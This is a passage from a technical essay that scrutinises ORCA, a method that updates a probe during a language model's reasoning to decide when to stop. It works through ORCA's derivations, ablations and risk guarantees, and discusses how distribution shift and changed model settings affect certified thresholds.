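| 1. Calculation | (2, 0) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2. More calculation | (2, 0) | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 3. Result | (0, 2) | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 3. Still more calculation, instead of the result | (2, 0) | 0.73 | 0.40 |

Step 1 has a logit of 1 and a score of 0.731, so 2η s²(1 − s) = 0.144. Step 2 has a dot product of 4 with step 1, so its logit drops by 0.144 × (4 + 1) = 0.72, to 0.28. Step 3, which states the result, has a dot product of 0 with both earlier steps. Its logit therefore drops by only 0.144 because of step 1 and 0.140 because of step 2, from 1.5 to 1.22. If step 3 had been another calculation step, its logit would have dropped five times as much.

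When the result appears, the score rises by 0.20 with updates, compared with 0.09 with fixed weights. Step 1 still scores 0.73 because no update comes before it, so the updates don't make it easier to place a threshold in such a short trace. In a longer trace, the score for repeated calculation would keep falling, and so would the ten-step average.

### Does the probe detect novelty?

Zhou and colleagues describe the updated probe as an implicit novelty detector. Before the model finds the answer, the probe adapts to the reasoning typical of that problem. When a breakthrough shifts the hidden states, the adaptation no longer fits them and the score rises. The toy example reproduces this pattern, but it also shows how much the explanation depends on the starting weights.

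The updates lower the score of the result in step 3 from 0.82 to 0.77, raising it only relative to step 2. If the starting weights had been (0.5, 0.5), treating calculation and result alike, step 3 would have scored 0.67, lower than step 1, and any threshold low enough to stop the model at step 3 would already have stopped it at step 1. The updates also don't distinguish a breakthrough from a sudden digression. If both are equally unlike the earlier steps, their scores fall by the same small amount. Only the starting weights can rank the breakthrough higher, so Zhou and colleagues say that "novelty" here means the kind of transition learned in training.

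Reasoning models also tend to check a result once they have it. If a fourth step in the example repeats the features of the third, the score drops from 0.77 to 0.63, although the answer is equally correct. ORCA averages scores over ten steps, so stopping requires several high scores, but during those steps the updates already lower the score for the pattern that should trigger the stop.

Other stopping methods look for the opposite sign, that the model has begun to repeat itself. Wu and colleagues built one of their probes to score high when a step contains an answer but adds nothing new. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* presents PUMA, which relies on the observation that successive steps differ while a model explores and become more alike as it finishes. PUMA uses a small embedding model trained to compare each step with the one before and flag repetition. It then prompts the reasoning model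 for provisional answers and stops only if they agree and the model is confident in them. Across five models and five benchmarks, PUMA saved 26.2% of the tokens without loss of accuracy.

Both signals can be real, since a breakthrough is a change and the checking after it is repetition. Stopping at the change would save more computation, but waiting for the repetition gives the model time to catch a false breakthrough. PUMA's training also points to a weakness in ORCA's measure of similarity, which in the plain probe is the dot product of the unmodified hidden states. Two steps on the same topic can each advance the solution, and two differently worded steps can repeat the same check, so PUMA trains a model specifically to tell these cases apart.

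Those raw dot products may vary little from step to step. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026) describes each token's hidden state as a large vector shared by all tokens plus an individual part. Averaging over a passage keeps the shared vector and shrinks the individual parts. Cosine similarity is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1. If single tokens have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, the paper's formula gives 0.98 for the averages of two unrelated 50-token passages. The formula assumes that a passage's tokens are independent draws. Tokens in a reasoning step share a subject, so real steps should differ more. But even without averaging, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.57 between random texts for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller relative of the main model in the ORCA experiments.

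If every step of the toy example also has a third feature with the value 10, the factor φ·φ′ + 1 rises from 5 to 105 for a repeated step and from 1 to 101 for a new one. The updates then lower all later scores almost equally, so the probe requires stronger evidence as the trace gets longer, whether or not the reasoning is new. Subtracting the average vector first would restore the contrast, but Zhou and colleagues describe the plain probe as working directly on the hidden states and mention no such correction. The derivation alone therefore doesn't establish how much the probe responds to novelty in practice.

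### Learned projections

The probe described so far is the plain variant, which Zhou and colleagues call no-QK. It amounts to logistic regression that keeps learning during the trace. It has one weight per hidden-state number plus a bias, or 5,121 parameters for Qwen2.5-32B, and the inner loop updates all of them.

The second variant, QK, is partly based on the 2024 layer in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*. Two matrices, θ_K and θ_Q, each reduce the 5,120 numbers to 128. The inner loop computes its update from θ_K φ, while the stopping score uses θ_Q φ. The 2024 layer also had a third matrix to produce the reconstruction target, but ORCA doesn't need that matrix because its target is a constant. θ_K and θ_Q bring the total to about 1.3 million parameters. They are slow weights and stay fixed in use, so the inner loop changes only 128 weights and the bias.

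The same derivation applies, with one more distinction. Let k = σ(w·θ_K φ + b) be the score that enters the inner loss. An update then changes the logit of a later step by

−2η k²(1 − k)(θ_K φ · θ_Q φ′ + 1).

Training can therefore determine which similarities affect the score. It could remove the component that all hidden states share, or make the probe ignore the topic and respond to whether a step contains an answer. The design also allows training to make the product strongly negative for similar steps. Repetition would then raise the score, and the probe would behave more like PUMA. In the plain variant, φ plays both roles, so repetition always lowers the score.

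Research on the layers that inspired ORCA shows that this can happen in practice. The layers' designers usually explained the inner loop as memorisation. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, tested this explanation by reversing the inner loop, so that each update made the reconstruction worse, and retraining the models from scratch. A language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly from 16.43 to 16.19, and an image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.34% to 79.61%. In the unreversed models, extra inner steps at test time improved the reconstruction but made the predictions worse.

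Liu and colleagues explain this by writing the updates as a weighted sum over earlier inputs, as in the derivation above. The outer loop learns the projections that surround the sum, so it can compensate for a reversed sign. Their models also learn the target, which ORCA fixes at 0, so the result doesn't apply directly to ORCA. It still shows that the stated aim of an inner loop is a poor guide to what the trained system does. A comparable check for the QK probe would be to retrain it with the updates reversed and see whether the savings remain.

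### A trace on which only the updated probe stops

As an illustration, Zhou and colleagues compare the static probe with the plain updated one on a single test problem at a risk target of 0.1. The static probe's score climbs slowly after the first correct step but never reaches its threshold of 0.77, so the model uses its full budget and saves nothing. The updated probe's score starts at about 0.65, rises after the first correct step, and passes its threshold of 0.83 at step 22. This ends the reasoning 16 steps early and saves 41%.

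They credit both the learned starting weights and the updates. The derivation makes it doubtful that the updates helped in this trace. Every update has a target of 0, so it lowers the score of any later step for which φ·φ′ is above −1. If the hidden states share a large common part, as Mitra and Kumar describe, that holds for practically all steps. In that case, the rise from 0.65 to 0.83 must come from the starting weights, which would have scored the same steps even higher without the updates.

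The updates may still have contributed indirectly. If they hold down premature high scores on other problems, a lower threshold can pass certification, and the model can then stop earlier on problems like this one. This effect cannot be seen in a single trace. The updates are also not the only difference between the two probes, since the static one reads a compressed version of the hidden states and Zhou and colleagues trained it in the ordinary way.

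## Training the probe's starting point and testing which parts matter

ORCA's outer loop trains the starting weights in advance for a probe that will keep changing during each trace. Zhou and colleagues ran this loop on 3,000 problems with traces generated by DeepSeek-R1, about 150,000 steps in total. For each trace, the outer loop works as follows.

1. Start with the current weights w₀ and bias b₀, and run the probe through the whole trace, updating it after every step.
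2. Compare each score s with the true label y of that step, and add up the squared errors (s − y)².
3. Calculate how this sum would respond to a small change in w₀ and b₀, including the effect of that change on every update along the way.
4. Move w₀ and b₀ in the direction that reduces the sum, and go on to the next trace.

The variant with projections also adjusts θ_K and θ_Q in the last step, and an optional version adjusts the inner learning rate η.

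Differentiating through the updates is an established technique. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) used it in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* to train networks that could learn a new task from a few labelled examples in one or a few gradient steps. Their outer loop needs a collection of tasks, each with its own small dataset. Sun and colleagues, in their 2024 work on language-model layers, let the inner loop learn from a single sequence instead, so an ordinary training set of sequences is enough. In ORCA, each reasoning trace is such a sequence.

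### What differentiating through the updates changes

The starting weights affect later scores in two ways. By the update formula from the previous section, the second step of a trace has the logit

z₂ = w₀·φ₂ + b₀ − 2η s₁²(1 − s₁)(φ₁·φ₂ + 1).

The weights appear directly in the first term and indirectly in s₁, the score of the first step. Differentiating gives

∂z₂/∂w₀ = φ₂ − 2η s₁²(1 − s₁)(2 − 3s₁)(φ₁·φ₂ + 1) φ₁.

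Ordinary training would use only φ₂. For two identical calculation steps from the toy example, with features (2, 0), a learning rate of 0.5 and a first score of 0.5, the indirect effect cancels 31% of the direct one. This happens because larger starting weights raise the first score, which strengthens the first update and partly offsets the rise in the second score. Above a score of two thirds, the indirect effect changes sign because higher scores then produce weaker updates.

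At ORCA's usual learning rate of 0.01, the correction in this example would be only 0.6%. It would be larger for real hidden states, which have thousands of dimensions and can have much larger norms. As the learning rate η approaches 0, the correction disappears and the outer loop becomes ordinary training.

The alternative is to train the starting weights as if they would stay fixed, then update them in use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) calls this TTT-naive and describes it as the mainstream approach in earlier work on language models that adapt to the text they are reading. ORCA's outer loop takes the updates into account during training, but it truncates the differentiation, so it doesn't follow every indirect effect through the trace. It also optimises the accuracy of individual scores, while the savings depend on when a ten-step average reaches a threshold.

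### Cumulative labels

The outer loop needs a true label for every step. Zhou and colleagues use cumulative labels, which are 0 until the first correct answer and 1 from then on, whatever the model writes afterwards. Consistency labels switch to 1 at the first answer that matches the full-budget answer. In the 48-step trace described earlier, the correct answer first appears in step 38, so the labels would be 37 zeros followed by 11 ones, even though steps 39 and 40 cast doubt on the result.

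The cumulative label gives the probe a single transition to locate. It also suits Learn-then-Test, because stopping later can never turn a success into an error, so the error rate can only rise as the threshold falls. But some wrong answers no longer count as errors. If a model finds the right answer at step 20, replaces it with a wrong one at step 25 and stops at step 30, the user receives a wrong answer but the label records a success. Such cases may not be rare, since further reasoning sometimes overturns a correct answer.

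When the probe is in use, every update has a target of 0, which matches the true label before the transition but not after it. If the averaged score in the 48-step trace reached the threshold only at step 44, the updates after steps 38 to 43 would push down scores that the outer loop had trained to be close to 1.

The outer loop can prepare the starting weights for this conflict only if the inner updates during training also keep the target at 0 after the transition. Zhou and colleagues do not make clear whether they do. They write that the inner-loop label can come from known answers during training, but also that "supervision enters only through the outer objective". If the inner updates used the true labels in training, they raised the scores after the transition, and the probe will not have that help when it is used.

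### Removing parts of the method

Zhou and colleagues tested reduced versions of ORCA at δ = 0.1, using supervised labels and hidden states from Qwen2.5-32B.

| Probe | Training | Updates in use | Savings | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Outer loop | Yes | 47.5% | 11.0% |
| Plain | Ordinary | No | 23.9% | 9.5% |
| With projections | Outer loop | Yes | 41.4% | 10.3% |
| With projections | Ordinary | No | 39.4% | 10.8% |
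| With projections | None (random weights) | Yes | 25.4% | 9.9% |
| With projections | None (random weights) | No | 17.3% | 9.1% |
| Static probe on 256 numbers | Ordinary | No | 38.0% | 10.5% |

For the plain probe, the full method saves twice as much as ordinary training. Zhou and colleagues conclude that meta-learning, their term for training with the outer loop, is the key contributor, but the ordinarily trained plain probe is a weak baseline. The static probe of Wu and colleagues reduces the hidden state before weighting it, but the result is still a weighted sum of the original 5,120 numbers. With the right weights, the plain probe would therefore give exactly the same scores as the static probe, yet ordinary training produced weights that saved 14 points less.

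Zhou and colleagues blame overfitting because the plain probe has 5,121 parameters and the 150,000 training steps come from only 3,000 problems. Whatever the cause, much of the jump from 23.9% to 47.5% comes from fixing a training failure that dimension reduction also avoids. The static probe's 38.0% is a better reference for what a fixed probe can do. With projections, which also reduce the dimension, the full method gains only two points over ordinary training.

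The error rates also differ, and a rule that makes more errors can stop earlier. Across ORCA's results at different risk targets, each additional percentage point of error goes with roughly three more points of savings. The plain probes' error rates differ by 1.5 points, which would explain about 5 points of the 24-point difference in their savings.

Even random weights save 17.3%, but some savings require no information about the reasoning. Stopping at the first step on a random tenth of the problems would save almost 10% of the steps and cause errors on at most 10% of the problems.

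Updates raise the random probe's savings to 25.4%. The random probes with and without updates are the only pair in the table that differ in nothing else, so updating can evidently help a probe that has learned nothing. A trained probe may already contain the information that the updates add here. The gain could also have a trivial cause. With two unrelated random projections, the product θ_K φ · θ_Q φ′ may be strongly negative for most pairs of steps. If so, every update would raise the later scores, and the probe would work as a step counter, much like a static token budget.

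### Probe size, training time and data

Larger projections made the probe worse. Savings were 44.0% when the projections reduced the hidden state to 32 numbers, 41.4% with the standard 128 and 39.8% with 512. The plain probe did better than all of them with far fewer parameters. It also tolerated longer training, measured in epochs (passes through the training problems):

| Epochs | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
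|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probe | 44.3% | 47.5% | 47.6% | 46.4% |
| With projections | 41.4% | 38.7% | 35.7% | 32.4% |

Zhou and colleagues chose 20 epochs for the plain probe and 10 for every version with projections. They appear to have chosen these numbers using the test problems, because the savings at those epochs are identical to the main test results. This matters little for the plain probe, whose savings are nearly flat from 20 epochs onwards. It matters more for the controls, which used ordinary training but ran for the numbers of epochs selected for the full method. If ordinary training of the plain probe overfits, fewer epochs might have given savings much higher than 23.9%.

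Changes to the projections had modest effects. Normalising the features raised savings from 41.4% to 45.1%, and using one shared matrix for both projections gave 44.9%. With a shared matrix, repeating a step can only lower its score, so the probe doesn't seem to need the ability to treat repetition as a sign that the model has finished. Liu and colleagues also saw small changes when they used the same projection for updating and reading out in test-time training layers. A language model's perplexity went from 16.43 to 16.18, and an image classifier's accuracy went from 79.34% to 79.18%. Letting the outer loop learn η gave ORCA savings of 42.1%, barely more than with the fixed rate.

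With 500 training problems, the plain probe saved 38.5%, about as much as its predecessor, the static probe, saved with all 3,000. Its savings rose to 45.0% with 2,000 problems and 47.5% with 3,000, with no sign of levelling off. These results support the method as a whole, but the probe used both the outer loop and the updates at every training size, so they don't show how much each contributes.

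### The contribution of the updates

Online Reasoning Calibration is named for its updates, and the explanation for its performance under distribution shift depends on them. But in the ablations, all the probes trained in the outer loop were updated in use, and all those given ordinary training were left fixed. The later version of the paper, which includes ten repeated runs, also has no result for a probe trained in the outer loop and then left fixed. The extra savings could therefore come from the updates, better starting weights or both.

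Zhou and colleagues tested five inner learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1. The savings stayed between 46.1% and 46.3% with supervised labels, and were 41.8% at every rate with consistency labels. (The main experiments use a rate of 0.01, within this range, but saved 47.5%. The ten repeated runs varied by only about 0.4 points, so the learning-rate test probably had a slightly different setup.) Zhou and colleagues regard the result as robustness, since operators don't have to tune the rate. But the size of an update for a given score is proportional to the learning rate, so a hundredfold change in update strength made practically no difference to the savings.

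That is hard to explain if the updates are useful. Suppose one update at a rate of 0.001 lowers the next logit by 0.05, which is barely noticeable. At a rate of 0.1, the same update would lower it by 5, enough to take a score from 0.65 to 0.01. If the drop is instead 0.05 at the higher rate, it is 0.0005 at the lower rate, and even 40 updates add up to only 0.02, so the probe barely changes. Unless something compensates, updates of the right strength at one end of the range would be far too strong or far too weak at the other.

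Several things could explain why changing the learning rate made little difference. Each rate has its own certified threshold, which compensates for any uniform lowering of the scores, so the updates might lower the scores a lot without affecting the results. If Zhou and colleagues retrained the probe for each rate, the outer loop might also have compensated for the change. Their description fits that procedure, but it also fits changing the rate only at test time. If they did the latter, the same starting weights worked equally well with updates a tenth as strong as in training, which suggests that switching the updates off would do little harm.

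If they did retrain, lowering η should move the savings towards the ordinary plain probe's 23.9%, because it brings the outer loop closer to ordinary training. But at η = 0.001 the savings were still 46%. Either that rate is still large for hidden states of this size, or the two kinds of training differ in more than the updates.

### The experiment that would measure it

In *MT3*, Bartler, Bühler and colleagues (2021) ran the missing comparison for image classifiers. They trained on clean photographs and tested on photographs with 15 kinds of severe corruption, such as blur, noise and fog. The inner loop took one gradient step on each test image to make the internal representations of altered copies of that image more similar. The ordinary training they compared this with used the same tasks and image alterations, but no inner step. The table shows average accuracy over three runs on CIFAR-10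 (photographs from 10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes).

| Training | CIFAR-10, fixed in use | CIFAR-10, updated in use | CIFAR-100, fixed in use | CIFAR-100, updated in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 73.5% | 39.4% | 39.1% |
| Through the updates | 71.4% | 75.6% | 39.3% | 40.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the updates improved the model prepared for them by 4.2 points and slightly harmed the unprepared model. But the preparation also made the model worse without updates, so with updates it beat the best fixed model by only 1.6 points. Comparing the prepared model only with and without updates would have overstated the gain from the whole approach.

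Training through the updates can also produce a starting point that works better even without any updates. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) examined image classifiers trained with the method of Finn and colleagues. With five labelled examples per class, accuracy was 63.1% when every layer adapted to the new task and 61.0% when only the last layer did. They then removed the last layer and classified each image by its similarity to the labelled examples, with no gradient steps. Networks trained through the updates scored 61.5% this way, compared with 54.4% for networks with ordinary classification training.

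The analogy with ORCA is loose. These classifiers had labelled examples of each new task, and ORCA's plain probe is a single layer, of the kind that Raghu and colleagues found must be updated if it is kept. Still, their result shows that when training through the updates helps, the benefit need not come from making updates during use.

An experiment could measure how much the updates contribute to ORCA by keeping the starting weights from the outer loop, setting η to 0 in use, and certifying a new threshold on the same calibration problems. The new threshold is needed because scores are generally higher without the updates, so the old one would stop the model too early. The updates' contribution to that probe is the drop in savings on the same test problems at equal error rates. The experiment also needs a strong fixed probe for comparison, trained on the same data with its own choice of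 dimension and epochs, and it should include the unfamiliar benchmarks, where adaptation is supposed to matter most. If the outer-loop probe still saved about 47% on familiar problems with its updates off, the outer loop would simply be a better way to train a static probe. If its savings fell to 38% or below, ORCA's advantage over the static probe would depend entirely on the updates.

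## What the risk guarantee covers when inputs change

ORCA's risk guarantee holds whether or not the updates improve the probe. Zhou and colleagues prove it by treating the whole method as a black box, so the proof applies to any rule that starts afresh on each problem. For the same reason, the proof cannot show that updating the probe protects against unfamiliar inputs.

### The proof

Let X be a problem, Y its correct answer and U all the randomness in one run, such as the model's random choice of words. For a given threshold λ, the procedure, including the updates to the probe, is one function that turns X and U into an answer. The error R is 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.

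Zhou and colleagues assume that the calibration problems and the new problem are independent draws from one population, that every run uses fresh randomness, and that w₀ and the other trained settings come from separate data. The argument then has four steps.

1. The probe returns to w₀ before every problem, so the error on problem i depends only on that problem and its own run: Rᵢ = g(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, Uᵢ), with the same function g for every i.
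2. Applying one function separately to each member of an exchangeable sequence gives another exchangeable sequence, because swapping two problems merely swaps their errors. If the problems are independent draws, so are the errors.
3. The number of errors on n calibration problems therefore follows a binomial distribution with the rule's true risk r(λ), as the binomial test requires.
4. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from cautious to aggressive, then gives P(r(λ\*) ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε.

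Step 3 requires independence, a stronger condition than exchangeability. If a single coin toss decided whether the problems, in calibration and in use, were all easy or all hard, the sequence would be exchangeable, but the error count would not be binomial.

The outer loop trains on data separate from the calibration problems. Otherwise, the probe would probably make fewer errors on those problems than on new ones, and the test could certify a threshold that is too low.

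The guarantee also covers only the problems included in the error rate. Zhou and colleagues leave out problems on which the full trace never reaches a correct answer, because stopping early cannot make those worse. If a model cannot solve 10% of its problems and the stopping rule fails on 10% of the rest, the measured error rate is 10%, but 19% of all answers are wrong.

### Why the weights must not carry over

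Sun and colleagues let their image classifier carry its updated weights from one image to the next. On small corrupted photographs, it was often more than ten percentage points more accurate than a comparable model with fixed weights. ORCA can't make gains of this kind because it resets its weights between inputs.

Without the reset, step 1 of the proof fails because the error on problem i would depend on all the problems before it. Each position in the sequence would then have its own function gᵢ. The errors would be neither independent nor equally likely, and the rule would have no single risk r(λ) to certify.

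Suppose the chance of an error rose steadily from 2% on the first of 1,000 calibration problems to 14% on the last. The expected number of errors would be 80, few enough to pass at δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. But the first problem after calibration would already have an error risk of about 14%. With ORCA's target of 0, the chance of an error would more likely fall over time. Carried-over updates would keep lowering the scores, so the model would stop later and later until the savings disappeared.

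An operator can still use earlier problems to adapt the probe, because the proof allows any starting weights that do not depend on the calibration data. The operator could adapt the probe on one batch of problems, freeze the resulting weights as the new w₀, and certify a threshold on a different batch, resetting the weights to w₀ after every problem.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) presents an alternative for models that keep changing. It tracks risk across the whole sequence of models, using statistical tests that need no labels from the test stream, and raises an alarm when a lower bound on the current risk exceeds an upper bound on the original model's risk. The alarm can limit the damage from harmful drift, but unlike a certificate, it gives no assurance in advance.

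### Changes within a trace

In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues write that updating the probe allows "valid confidence estimates under distributional shift". Their examples of such shift are changes in thought patterns between stages of reasoning and changes in the prompt population.

The guarantee does hold when inputs change between stages, because it applies to each problem as a whole, but it doesn't depend on the updates. The proof stays the same if we set the learning rate η to 0, so a static probe has an equally valid guarantee, as does a static token budget or even a rule that stops at random. Updating can only help by saving more steps at the same risk target.

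The guarantee applies to the answers the procedure returns, not to the probe's scores, so a threshold of 0.83 does not mean that 83% of the answers at that score are right. The error rate can also differ between early and late stops. Suppose the model attempts 1,000 problems. It stops within ten steps on 300 and gets 60 of them wrong, and it stops later on the other 700 and gets 20 wrong. The overall error rate is 8%, which meets a 10% target, but the rate is 20% for early stops and about 3% for late ones.

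### A different mix of problems

The theorem doesn't cover a change in the prompt population, because it assumes that the new problem comes from the same population as the calibration problems. How much this matters depends on how the rule's errors are distributed.

In an invented example, 90% of the calibration problems are easy and 10% are hard. At the chosen threshold, the stopping rule fails on 5% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones. Its risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. With 5,000 calibration problems, this rule would almost certainly pass the test at δ = 0.1.

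Now the users change and half of their problems are hard. The model, the probe and the threshold are the same, and the rule is no worse on either kind of problem, but its overall risk rises to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%. The certificate is still correct for the old population, and more calibration problems from that population would only give a more precise estimate of its 8.5% risk. The risk exceeds the 10% target as soon as more than one problem in seven is hard.

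This shift is relatively mild, since the calibration set contains both groups and an operator could measure the error rate in each. If users bring a kind of problem that the calibration set lacks, the operator can't measure its error rate directly from the calibration data. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, both the static and the updated probes had error rates between 21% and 33% on GPQA science questions, against a target of 10%.

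### How far the risk can rise

A general bound limits how much the risk can increase when inputs come from a new population Q instead of the calibration population P. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations that do not overlap.

Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, prove that the average of any quantity between A and B differs between the two populations by at most (B − A) × TV(P, Q). An error is either 0 or 1, so for every threshold

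r_Q(λ) ≤ r_P(λ) + TV(P, Q).

A certified rule has a risk of at most δ + TV(P, Q) on the new population, with probability at least 1 − ε.

In the example, the share of hard problems rises from 10% to 50%. If the distribution of problems within each group doesn't change, the distance is 0.4, and the bound on the new risk is 8.5% + 40% = 48.5%. The error rates of the two groups differ by 35 points, so the actual risk rises by 0.4 × 35 = 14 points, to 22.5%. The bound is higher because it covers the worst case, in which the rule always fails on the added hard problems and never failed on the easy ones they replaced.

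The bound can be useful when the change is small and its size is known. If an operator knows that at most 3% of the problems will come from a new source and the rest will be as before, the distance is at most 0.03. A rule certified at δ = 0.07 then has a risk of at most 10%, whatever the new problems are.

When the subject changes, the bound is usually uninformative. Few questions could belong to both competition mathematics and graduate chemistry, so the distance is close to 1 and the bound is close to or above 100%. Irrelevant differences also increase the distance. If every calibration prompt began with "Problem:" and every new prompt with "Question:", the distance would be 1 even if the error rate stayed the same.

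Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, object that a similar bound for ordinary classifiers uses a distance that takes the maximum over all possible events, although only those on which the classifier can err matter. They add that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from finite samples without further assumptions. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, also say that estimating it is impractical without knowing the probability densities of both populations.

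Ben-David and colleagues replace it with a distance that considers only the events on which two classifiers of a given type can disagree. Unlabelled samples from both populations are enough to estimate this distance. But their bound also includes the lowest combined error that any single classifier of that type could achieve on the two populations, and estimating this error requires labels from the new population.

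Some related bounds for conformal methods allow every calibration case to come from a different distribution. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage by a weighted sum of total variation distances, which can give little weight to cases unlike the new one. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) has an unweighted version that adds up the distances for all calibration cases. With 1,000 cases, a distance of only 0.001 for each means the bound would allow the error rate to rise by 100 percentage points.

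*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) obtains tighter bounds for prediction sets from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. When this distance is computed on the scores, input differences that leave the scores unchanged do not affect it. In one of the paper's examples, the total variation bound could not guarantee 90% coverage at any setting, while the new bound led to a method that reaches 90% as the sample grows. However, the scores are those of the correct answers, so measuring the distance directly requires labelled cases from the new population, and an operator with enough of those can recalibrate instead.

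### When updating the probe could help

The updates could still make a stopping rule more robust in practice. In the example, the risk rises because errors are much more common on hard problems than on easy ones. Updating helps when the mix of problems changes, provided it lowers the error rate on the hard ones. This is plausible when the probe is overconfident on hard problems, because the updates reduce later scores most when early scores are fairly high.

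Part of that benefit can disappear when Learn-then-Test chooses the threshold. The table continues the invented example.

| Stopping rule | Errors on easy problems | Errors on hard problems | Risk with 10% hard | Risk with 50% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static probe | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 22.5% |
| Updated probe, cautious threshold | 5% | 15% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Updated probe, lower threshold | 7% | 22% | 8.5% | 14.5% |

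With the cautious threshold, the updated probe's risk stays at 10% even when half the problems are hard. But its risk on the calibration mix is only 6%, so the test also certifies lower thresholds, and ORCA selects the lowest one that passes. That threshold saves more steps but brings the risk on the calibration mix back up to 8.5%. On the new mix, the updated probe's risk still rises less than the static probe's, because the two groups' error rates are 15 points apart instead of 35, but it exceeds the target.

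ORCA's training does not ensure that this gap narrows. The outer loop minimises the total squared error over its training traces, so when most of those are easy, it can reduce the total mainly by improving on easy problems. Whether updating reduces errors on unfamiliar problems therefore has to be tested experimentally.

### Changed model settings

A model's outputs can change even when its inputs stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured how much this affects prediction sets. They tested eight small language models on four benchmarks with fixed answer options, using all twelve combinations of four temperatures between 0.5 and 2 and three numerical precisions (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit). Operators often lower the precision (quantization) to save memory.

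Temperature matters even when the model only scores the given options, because it changes how the probability is spread over them. Suppose a model at temperature 2 gives four one-word options probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12, and the second option is correct. Calibration at this temperature has set a cut-off of 0.25, so the prediction set contains the first two options. At temperature 0.5, the same model gives 0.73, 0.23, 0.03 and 0.01. The options are still in the same order, but the correct one is now below the cut-off and is left out of the set.

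Doula and Mühlhäuser show that a change in the inputs can in principle reduce coverage to zero. If every calibration score is 0 and every test-time score is 1, the threshold is 0 and no prediction set contains the right answer.

In the main experiment, the models ran at 4-bit precision and temperature 0.5. The threshold came from calibration either at those settings or at one of the other eleven combinations of precision and temperature. The table shows coverage averaged over the eight models, with a target of 90%. The last column uses the least suitable calibration settings for each model.

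| Benchmark | Same settings | Different settings, average | Different settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

An operator without labels might mistake the failure for an improvement, because smaller sets look more informative. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, the average set shrank from 7.1 options with matched settings to 4.0 with mismatched ones, and the smaller sets left out the right answer more than a third of the time.

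The effect can also go in the other direction. On DBpedia-14, which asks for one of 14 topic labels, Qwen2.5-7B had 94.6% coverage with mismatched thresholds in the main experiment. When Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over all four temperatures in use, its coverage was 56.7%, and the average set contained 0.58 labels, so at least 42% of the sets were empty. A likely reason is that the model is right more than 90% of the time on this benchmark, so its matched threshold admits only answers with fairly high probabilities. A low temperature raises the probabilities of correct answers, so more of them are admitted, while a high temperature pushes them below the threshold. On MMLU-Pro, the sets must include many correct answers with low probabilities, and a low temperature reduces those probabilities further.

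Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and precision can each cause the problem alone. Their averages do not fully separate the two effects, because each average holds one factor fixed only for the model in use, while both factors still vary among the calibration settings. They also offer no way to predict which changes will cause harm.

The audit tests multiple-choice answers, not stopping rules, so it is only indirect evidence about ORCA. But ORCA's probe uses hidden states, which change with numerical precision, and the temperature affects the text of every trace. A similar mismatch could arise from ORCA's own experiments, in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the traces and Qwen2.5-32B only supplied the hidden states. The test was fair because this was true of both the calibration and test traces, but the threshold's guarantee does not extend to traces that Qwen2.5-32B writes.

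### Choosing a threshold for several settings

An operator who knows the current settings can calibrate once for each combination and look up the right threshold. Choosing a threshold is harder when the settings are hidden, for example because an outside provider runs the model and changes them without notice.

Pooling the calibration cases from all settings gives the right coverage on average if the settings occur in the same proportions in use as in the calibration data. It doesn't guarantee that coverage in each setting. In the main experiment, pooled calibration achieved only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro.

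Max-threshold calibration is more cautious. It computes a separate threshold for each combination of settings and always uses the largest. A larger threshold can only add options to a prediction set, so for any combination on the list, the set contains everything that combination's own threshold would have included, and coverage is at least 90%. The guarantee does not extend to settings that the operator never tried.

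Doula and Mühlhäuser also propose a two-stage method that tries to infer the settings from the model's output. For each input, it calculates the prediction set's size under each threshold. A small classifier uses these sizes to list the plausible combinations of settings, and the method applies the largest threshold among those combinations. The list may omit the true combination up to 5% of the time, and each threshold may miss the right answer up to 5% of the time, so overall coverage is at least 90%. Unlike the max-threshold guarantee, this is an average over the settings in use.

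Both methods restored coverage in nearly all cases but made the sets larger. The next table gives the set size at 4-bit precision, averaged over the eight models and four temperatures.

| Benchmark | Matched threshold | Max-threshold | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (5 options) | 2.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| DBpedia-14 (14 labels) | 1.6 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (up to 10 options) | 7.1 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
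| MobileActions | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

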